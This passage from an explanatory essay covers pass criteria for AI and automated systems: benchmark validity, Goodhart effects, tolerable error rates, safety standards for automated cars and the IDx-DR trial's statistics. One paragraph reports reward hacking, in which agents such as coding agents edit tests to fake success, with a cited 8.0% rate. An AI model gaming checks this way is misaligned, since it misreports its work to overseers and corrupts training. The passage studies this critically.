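Illness is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra help. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare note that such programmes assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. If extra appointments do little for the very sickest, a programme with a perfect measure of illness would still give some of the help to the wrong people. Measuring the benefit directly would require a trial in which only some patients got the help.

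### Construct validity in tests of language models

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how far a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Developers face the same problem when they test a language model for "reasoning" or "harmlessness". They usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

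Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% used readily available data. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject.

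These percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse. But the main finding, that nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere, would hold even if experts disagreed about many of the individual codes.

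Convenient data can subtly distort a result. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger ones. The format of a question can also affect the result. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't name the capital will still pick the right answer from the list.

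The review makes eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the subject and measure its parts separately;
- remove difficulties that have nothing to do with it, such as a fussy answer format;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- check whether the tasks have leaked into training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- study the errors;
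- explain why the benchmark is valid.

Studying the errors probably takes the least work of these for a developer who has to use somebody else's benchmark. If a model fails a test of medical reasoning mostly because it writes "10 milligrams" where the answer key has "10 mg", the score measures formatting more than medical reasoning.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also describes two statistical checks that go back to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). Tests of safety can easily fail the second check. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether scores on common safety benchmarks follow a model's general capability and the computing power that went into it. If they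 do, a developer could report progress on safety every time it released a larger model. A more capable model may well have fewer accidents, but it could also do more harm if misused, and a single score that rises with capability would hide that risk.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The company wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be, rather than what the model is able to do. This covers people who ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, and people who mean no harm but could be harmed, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

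The question about the dose shows why testers should start from the harm. Refusals are the easiest thing to count in a safety test, and refusing a request for self-harm instructions is at least close to the right response. But a parent who asks about a child's medicine and gets a refusal may guess the dose. Scoring answers to that question takes more work than counting refusals, because testers have to know the correct dose and check whether the model gave it, asked for the child's weight, or sent the parent to a pharmacist.

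### What happens when developers optimise for a proxy

A proxy that works well at first can stop working once developers try to improve it, an effect often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of two independent parts, its real ability and its knack for the particular test, and that both follow a normal distribution across systems. The expected lead in ability is then

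lead in score × Vₐ/(Vₐ + Vₖ),

where Vₐ is the variance of ability and Vₖ is the variance of the knack. If the two are equal, a system that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better in ability. Now suppose that some developers find the knack easier to improve, perhaps by training on similar questions, and its variance grows to four times that of ability. The same 10-point lead now stands for only 2 points of ability. The test has not changed, but a high score has become weaker evidence.

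This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve results on the same benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit it. They discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though it had become a weaker proxy.

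AI agents can also exploit a proxy themselves. Developers often train an agent by rewarding measurable signs of success, and the agent may learn to produce those signs without doing the work. For example, a coding agent can edit the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in November 2026, reports a reward hacking rate of 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. If an agent cheated in 8% of runs and an automatic checker accepted every cheat, a reported success rate of 90% would mean a real one of 82%. A developer who then used the checker's results to train the agent further would reward the cheating along with the work.

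Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents memorisation, but developers who can see their scores and keep adjusting their models to raise them can still end up fitting the test. A second measure of the same harm, which nobody has used during development, gives stronger protection. If the main measure improves from one version to the next and the second does not, the developer has probably made the model better at the main test without reducing the harm.

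### Why convenient measures persist

Developers have good reasons to use convenient measures, including cost. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are easy to score, while free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate. A developer can also run a cheap test on every new version and find out within an hour whether a change has broken something. It could not run a clinical trial that often, and deaths from missed melanomas would take years to appear.

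Cheap tests are also easy to repeat. Over 81% of the benchmarks in the review score at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, which gives the same result whoever does the scoring. Expert judges are better at recognising a politely worded dangerous answer, but they disagree with one another, and the developer may not be able to hire the same ones next year.

The strongest reason to use a standard measure is probably that it makes products easier to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) report in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. Developers who published safety results mostly chose their own narrow sets of tests, so outsiders could not tell which model was safer. The team therefore ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. A measure tailored to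 one hospital's patients may reflect the harm there much better than a standard one, but it does little to help another hospital choose between products.

One of those five benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, shows the limits of a convenient measure. It consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and a classifier labels each reply safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish between models. The test can still work as a minimum requirement, since a model that failed it would have an obvious problem, but passing it is poor evidence that a model would handle a subtle request well.

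Some tests measure the harm much more directly. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts benchmarks with contextual evaluations, which aim to measure how access to a model changes what happens in the real world. Contextual evaluations take more time and people, so it makes sense to save them for the most important decisions. The developer of the mole system could test every new version on its stored photographs and then, before release, pay dermatologists to examine a random sample of patients whose moles the system had not flagged. The examinations would find some of the melanomas that never reach a pathologist.

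## Deciding how much error is tolerable

After choosing a measure, a developer has to choose the value that counts as a pass. The buyer of the mole system based this value on present practice, requiring a sensitivity of 85% because general practitioners now refer 80% of melanomas. Developers and regulators can also compare a system with a particular kind of person, start from an amount of harm they consider tolerable, demand every safeguard that is worth its cost, or weigh the total benefits and drawbacks of release. These methods can give very different limits for the same system.

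### From tolerable harm to an error rate

Suppose people will use a system a million times a year, one failure in 50 seriously injures somebody, and two serious injuries a year are tolerable. Two injuries correspond to 100 failures, and 100 failures in a million uses is 1 failure per 10,000 uses. In general,

highest tolerable failure rate = tolerable injuries per year / (uses per year × injuries per failure),

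which here is 2/(1,000,000 × 1/50), or 1/10,000.

A limit on the failure rate does not limit total harm, which also depends on how often people use the system. If they use it ten million times a year, the same rate produces 1,000 failures and 20 injuries. To stay at two injuries, the developer would have to cut the rate to 1 in 100,000. Whether that is necessary depends on what the extra uses replace. If they replace a more dangerous procedure, total injuries fall as use grows, and the old limit may be enough. If people would otherwise have done nothing, the extra uses add 18 injuries. The criterion should therefore state the number of uses it assumes, so that somebody recalculates the limit when use exceeds that number.

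The least certain input is usually the share of failures that injure someone. If the true share is one in ten, a system that just meets the limit will injure ten people a year instead of two. The average can also hide clusters, since two injuries a year might mean 20 in one afternoon every ten years. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a fleet of automated cars shares one computer driver, so a defective update or a large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once.

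In United States aviation, the tolerable probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The number comes partly from experience. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Certification guidance set that rate as the target for all system failures combined and divided it equally among an assumed 100 or so kinds of catastrophic failure, which gives one in a billion for each.

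This method suits machines whose failures engineers can list and whose parts have known failure rates, but nobody can list all the ways a learned system might misread a street. The number is also less absolute than it looks, because it was originally based on the accident record of older planes.

Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, safety regulation usually requires the operator to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

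ALARP can require more than a fixed limit. Suppose the mole system already meets its 85% limit, and a second photograph of each mole would let it catch one more melanoma per 10,000 patients. If the second photograph adds one minute per patient, catching that melanoma takes about 167 hours of staff time. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate to finding a cancer early, so the clinics would have to take the second photograph even though the system had passed without it.

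Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, the uses the Act bans are intolerable, and high-risk systems are tolerable only once their providers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But ALARP does not supply the numerical limits that the Act leaves out, and the company that estimates a safeguard's cost is often the one that would pay for it. ALARP therefore works better as an addition to a fixed limit than as a substitute for one.

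### No worse than present practice

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. People already live with the present risk, so nobody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable. The weakness is that present practice may be poor. For example, if practitioners referred only 40% of melanomas, a system that referred 41% would pass.

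Sometimes a buyer will accept a system that is slightly worse than current practice because it has some other advantage, such as a shorter wait. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention triage, where a system that performs below the existing procedure may still be appropriate because it helps a clinic see the most urgent patients first. In clinical trials, the largest acceptable loss is called the non-inferiority margin.

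Suppose the buyer of the mole system sets a margin of three percentage points below the practitioners. In a trial, the system catches 79% of melanomas and the practitioners 80%, a difference of −1 point. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5, the system passes, because even the bottom of the interval is within the margin. If the trial is smaller and the interval runs from −5 to +3, the system fails, even though it still catches 79%. Without a margin, the developer could have reported the smaller trial as showing "no significant difference", a result that is easy to get by testing very few patients.

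Before agreeing to the margin, the buyer should work out how much harm it allows. If there are 2,000 melanomas among a million patients a year, a margin of three percentage points allows up to 60 more missed melanomas a year. The buyer should accept it only if the shorter wait is worth that harm.

Margins can also add up. If each of five products is three points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% even though every product passes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar danger with the most advanced AI models. Developers may compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, so risk can rise across the industry without showing up in any single comparison. The simple remedy for the mole system is to keep comparing new versions with the original practitioners.

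### Comparing a system with a person

When a person currently does the job, the developer has to decide what kind of person to compare the system with. The Law Commissions of the UK considered three standards for automated cars: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as one who never causes an accident through their own fault. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation paper, reports that everyone who responded had wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but that they disagreed beyond that.

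The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that in the United States alcohol or other impairment plays a part in 28% of road deaths, speeding in 26% and distraction in 9%. If impaired drivers cover only a small share of the miles, everyone else causes deaths at roughly 72% of the average rate. A self-driving car that matched the average would then cause almost 40% more deaths per mile than unimpaired drivers.

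The effect on deaths therefore depends on who switches to the new car. Koopman also notes that a 60-year-old is about 3.5 times as safe a driver as a 16-year-old. If careful 60-year-olds buy the cars first, deaths could rise even though the cars are safer than the average driver. The same cars could save many lives if they mostly took people home from bars.

The average also depends on where people drive and what they drive. Koopman and Widen cite about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK, so a car as safe as the average American driver would be about 2.6 times as deadly as the average British one. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. An automated car that stays on quiet city streets in good weather has to beat human drivers' record on those streets in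 that weather.

New cars also have safety equipment that many older ones lack. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is 10% safer than human drivers only because it has automatic emergency braking, while the computer driver makes the cars more dangerous than the same model driven by a person. They call this a risk subsidy. In an analysis they cite, early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off, though their cars still did much better than the national fleet. Comparing the automated car with an equally well-equipped car driven by a human would expose the problem.

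Even a fair comparison of total deaths can miss a change in who is killed. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that the public would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. Part of the objection is that the pedestrians never chose the risk and get none of the benefit.

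A competent person is a better reference than an average one, but a vaguer one, since there are no accident statistics for "competent drivers". The best performer sets a higher standard still, but a system that falls short of it might be much safer than what people have now. Some systems have no human to compare with, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice at night to people who would otherwise have asked no one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a new procedure requires working out the potential harms and judging whether they are acceptable, which leads back to calculating tolerable harm.

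### Three standards for automated cars

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving systems is justifiable only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the overall balance is positive, risks that the technology cannot avoid may be acceptable. Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. This criterion is also hard to apply before release, because deaths are so rare that a new fleet must drive an enormous number of miles to demonstrate an improvement.

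The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that automated cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads will be safer than they would otherwise be. In the draft principles of June 2026, the government sets the standard at the same level of safety as such drivers. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and because departing from international rules could delay the cars and their benefits.

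The draft does not include a numerical target either. The government explains that British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets one, accident records are incomplete in places, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision on release. It relies instead on behaviour that examiners can observe, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific reference person, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Some developers go further and build a mathematical model of an attentive driver to compare with their system in simulation.

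The government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to make the roads safer, but a car could pass every observed manoeuvre and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought of. This is presumably one reason the Act also requires yearly monitoring.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN adopted a similar reference in June, when it approved rules requiring driverless vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Under a proposed amendment to the guidance, published as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent human driver, and no single approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with different limits on error.

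"Absence of unreasonable risk", the third standard, is the most widely used and the least specific. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes it the top-level goal of the safety case for Waymo's driverless taxis. The paper takes its definition from an industry standard, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This is too general to work well as a pass criterion, so the developer then has to specify acceptance criteria that represent the absence of such a risk, and values that show they are met.

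EU law defines unreasonable risk more precisely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". This is close to a positive risk balance, with a requirement to compare like with like.

The same car can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose a car causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers on comparable roads but rolls through stop signs. It has a positive risk balance and would meet the EU's definition of acceptable overall risk, but it would fail the UK's draft principles, which require cars to obey traffic law. Conversely, British examiners could approve a car that drives impeccably in every test, even if it has covered too few miles for its developer to demonstrate a positive risk balance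 from road data.

### Whether to release cars that are only slightly safer

A cost-benefit analysis is used to find the limit that leads to the best total outcome, counting the losses from delay as well as the harm from errors. The best-known example for automated cars is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

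Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, so every year of delay costs lives if the cars are safer at all.
2. Automated cars improve with experience on the road, and they gain experience faster once many people use them.
3. People replace their cars slowly, so an early start means more automated cars on the road decades later.
4. Early release therefore saves more lives in the long run than waiting for near-perfection.

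RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in most cases over the short term and in all cases over the long term.

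The size of the gap depends heavily on the second and third premises, because cars that are 10% safer save few lives directly. If such cars drove 5% of American miles in a year with 37,000 deaths, they would prevent about 185 of them. Almost all of the benefit comes later, once the cars are much better and more common. If developers could make cars 90% safer just as quickly with small supervised fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths. RAND explains that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions about how fast the cars will improve and spread, and does not predict either. The agreement among the 500 scenarios therefore mainly reflects the model's logic and is weaker evidence about what will happen on the roads.

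Using the average driver as the benchmark matters here too. On the earlier figures, a car 10% safer than the average driver would still cause about 25% more deaths per mile than unimpaired drivers. A sober, careful buyer would take on extra risk, probably without knowing it.

Koopman and Widen object to exposing people today to more danger so that the technology can become safer for others later. Their objection counts strongly against releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, which a purely long-term calculation could justify. It has less force against a car that is actually 10% safer than human drivers on the same roads, though some groups could still be worse off. Koopman and Widen also expect at least some people with a stake in public safety to react badly to a pattern of crashes that a reasonably cheap design change might have prevented, even if total deaths fall. The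 principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would require that change regardless of the total.

It is also hard in practice to know whether a car is 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. A developer aiming for 10% could easily release a car that was 10% less safe. Requiring a larger improvement leaves room for error in the estimate.

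Then there is the public's reaction. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, had to shut down its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though its data showed a strongly positive risk balance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Kalra accepted this point as well. She warned that a backlash could bring the industry to a halt and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

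The argument is persuasive against demanding near-perfection, but it does not establish that a 10% improvement is enough. Waymo's record suggests that the two scenarios were not the only options. The company gained experience on real roads by operating its own taxis in a few places, without first putting barely better cars into mass use. Over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, it had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

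Cost-benefit analysis is harder to apply when some of the harms are not deaths. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty, and note that it deals poorly with harms that nobody can quantify. For a system that sorts benefit applications, an analyst can count the hours saved, but will probably make a rough guess at the distress of a family wrongly refused money, or leave it out.

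### What risk people accept, and who sets the number

Surveys suggest that people want machines to be much safer than humans. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which an automated car might be tolerable if it were four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents favoured holding automated cars to the standard of a competent and careful driver, and 39% were against. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, while others doubted that the cars could meet it.

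In six public workshops commissioned by the UK government, support for the "careful and competent driver" standard was moderate, but it grew when participants understood that this meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, which others liked.

A good safety record does not necessarily win trust. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites both Waymo's more recent figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and a survey in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to ask after each dramatic crash whether a human driver would have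 done better. If so, a favourable average will not reassure them much.

Survey answers alone don't determine what the limit should be. Waiting for cars that are a hundred times as safe would let people die in crashes that cars with a smaller safety advantage would have avoided, and a respondent who names that figure may not have considered the delay. Still, people have reasons to demand a wide margin when a company imposes a risk on them for profit, they cannot control it, and it could affect thousands of cars at once.

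In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to meet it. The AI Act mostly leaves this choice to providers, who know their systems best but lose money if the limit is too strict. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let the public inform the criteria for advanced AI, for instance through panels that include affected groups.

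Engineers and doctors are best placed to estimate how often people will use a system and how many of its failures will injure someone. They have no special authority on whether two injuries a year are tolerable, or whether an injured pedestrian should count the same as an injured passenger. People who may be injured, and people who would go without the system if the limit were too strict, should have a say in those judgements. A regulator can then use the estimates and judgements to set a maximum error rate, publish the calculation and require the developer to meet that limit.

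## How much testing it takes to show that a limit is met

Testers can try a system only on a sample of cases, so luck affects the result. A poor system may get easy cases and pass (a false pass, or type I error), and a good one may get hard cases and fail (a false fail, or type II error). If the mole system passes by luck, it harms patients whose melanomas it misses. A false fail also harms patients, because they go on relying on practitioners who refer only 80% of melanomas, but few people would trace that harm to the test.

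### How the limit, the sample size and the confidence trade off

The criterion for the mole system required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 85%. Such an interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so a system whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The criterion doesn't limit how often a system that is above 85% fails. With 100 melanomas in the test, a system has to catch at least 93 to pass. A system with a true sensitivity of 90%, five points above the limit, would pass only about 21% of the time.

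The remedy is to test more melanomas, and a short calculation gives a rough number. In a sample of n melanomas, the share that a system catches varies around its true sensitivity S with a standard deviation of √(S(1 − S)/n). To keep false passes down to 2.5%, the pass mark has to be 1.96 standard deviations above the limit L. To give a good system an 80% chance of passing, its true sensitivity has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the pass mark. The gap between L and S must cover both distances, so

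n = [(1.96 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.84 × √(S(1 − S))) / (S − L)]².

For a limit of 85%, this gives:

| True sensitivity | Melanomas needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 80 |
| 90% | about 360 |
| 87% | about 2,400 |

A system that only just beats the limit therefore needs a very large test. In the example population, where one mole in 500 is a melanoma, the test would need about 180,000 patients to find 360 melanomas.

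The buyer can reduce the number of melanomas needed from 360 to about 280 by accepting a 5% chance of a false pass. Alternatively, the buyer can ask the developer to show only that sensitivity exceeds 80%, rather than 85%, which takes about 110. Either choice is legitimate if the buyer makes it before the test, but a developer who has shown only that sensitivity exceeds 80% should not then claim that the system meets 85%.

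### The trial of IDx-DR

An otherwise careful medical trial blurred this distinction. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild eye damage caused by diabetes. Partly because of this trial, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

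In 2017, the team enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with the eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the system's answers.

IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To keep the company from influencing the result, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial, held the results, and blocked the company's access until the data were final.

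The plan contained two numbers for each measure, which are easy to confuse:

| | Value to rule out | Planning target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

To pass, the system had to do well enough to rule out both values in the first column, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass on each. The team used the planning targets, which are S in the formula, to work out the sample size. With L at 75%, S at 85% and an 85% chance of passing (which changes 0.84 to 1.04), the formula gives 149 people with the disease, the number the team planned for. The planned 682 people without the disease correspond to a 90% chance of passing on specificity. A system exactly as good as the targets would therefore have had about a 77% chance of passing both parts.

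The team could fully analyse 819 people. The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it. The lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, well above the required 75%, so the system passed on that measure. It also passed easily on specificity.

The estimated sensitivity exceeded 85%, but its interval includes values between 82% and 85%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would have about a 20% chance of catching at least 173 of 198 cases. The paper nevertheless reports that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints" and gives 85% as the endpoint for sensitivity.

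To show that its sensitivity was above 85%, the system would have had to catch about 179 of the 198 people with the disease. If its true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 people with the disease, ten times as many as this trial had, to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats 85%.

Passing was still a real achievement, because the trial ruled out a detection rate of 75% or lower. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. But a clinic that had set its own limit at 85% could not use this trial to show that IDx-DR met it.

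### Missing cases and the wrong mix of cases

Of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures, 73 are missing from the main analysis. Forty of them had no completed expert grading to check the system's result against. The team calculated a worst case in which the system was wrong about all 40, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above 75%, so the missing gradings could not have reversed the pass. But it is also below 85%, which is another reason not to treat 85% as proven.

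The other 33 people got no diagnosis because the system rejected their pictures as too poor. Ten of them had the disease, and counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity to 173 of 208, or 83%. A clinic that sends everyone without a usable picture to an eye doctor won't miss such patients, so either way of counting can be right. The criterion should specify which one applies.

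To get enough people with the disease, the statistician began recruiting patients with high blood sugar midway through the trial, following a procedure in the plan. This is called enrichment. Of the 319 analysed patients recruited this way, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other 500.

Enrichment saves time, but it can bring in sicker patients, whose disease is easier to spot. IDx-DR detected disease in 37 of the 38 people whose sight was threatened and in 136 of the other 160 people with the disease, or 85%. Including more severe cases would therefore have raised its sensitivity a little. The plan included a correction for enrichment when calculating specificity, but not sensitivity.

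A larger sample does not correct for a wrong mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7%. Testing on a million pictures in the wrong proportions would make each tester more certain of the wrong answer. Either tester could have got the right one by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares.

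Weighting works only if the testers know how the test differs from real use and have tested some cases of each kind. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier caught 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about ten points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a drop. In the laboratory test, the experts had judged the same flat pictures as the system, so the answer key left out some disease that shows up only in stereoscopic pictures. The trial also had a less selected group of patients and used photographs taken by novices. A larger laboratory test would have produced a narrower interval around 97% that still excluded the trial's figure.

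### Showing that failures are rare

For some systems the limit is a very low failure rate, and the testers hope to see no failures at all. Suppose that the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses. A system that fails exactly that often gets through one trial with probability 0.999 and through n independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

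0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For any low limit p, the number of trials needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 trials, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. To meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours by this test, a single plane would have to fly for more than 300,000 years without one.

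A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half as often as the limit allows, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has about a 74% chance. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. Testers should decide how many failures to allow before testing begins, as with the rest of the criterion.

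### How far automated cars would have to drive

The best-known use of this formula is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

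This is the lowest possible figure, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distances for a fleet that does have crashes, and for outcomes that are more common than death:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
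| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the fleet is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 5% chance of a false pass and a 20% chance of a false fail. If the test stopped at 5 billion miles, a fleet that was 20% less deadly would have a 50% chance of passing. With the last row's error rates, testing a fleet that was only 5% less deadly would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety through test drives alone and will also need other methods, such as simulation.

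In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one participant asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but this would not be a test before release, because the developer would have to put 100,000 cars on the road before it knew how deadly they were.

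Waymo's mileage has grown in much this way, through a commercial taxi service. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and the total had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). That is more than the 275 million miles in the calculation Kalra and Paddock published ten years earlier.

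Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the cities where it operates, so it does not report deaths separately. The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it comes from a national average, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in those cities.

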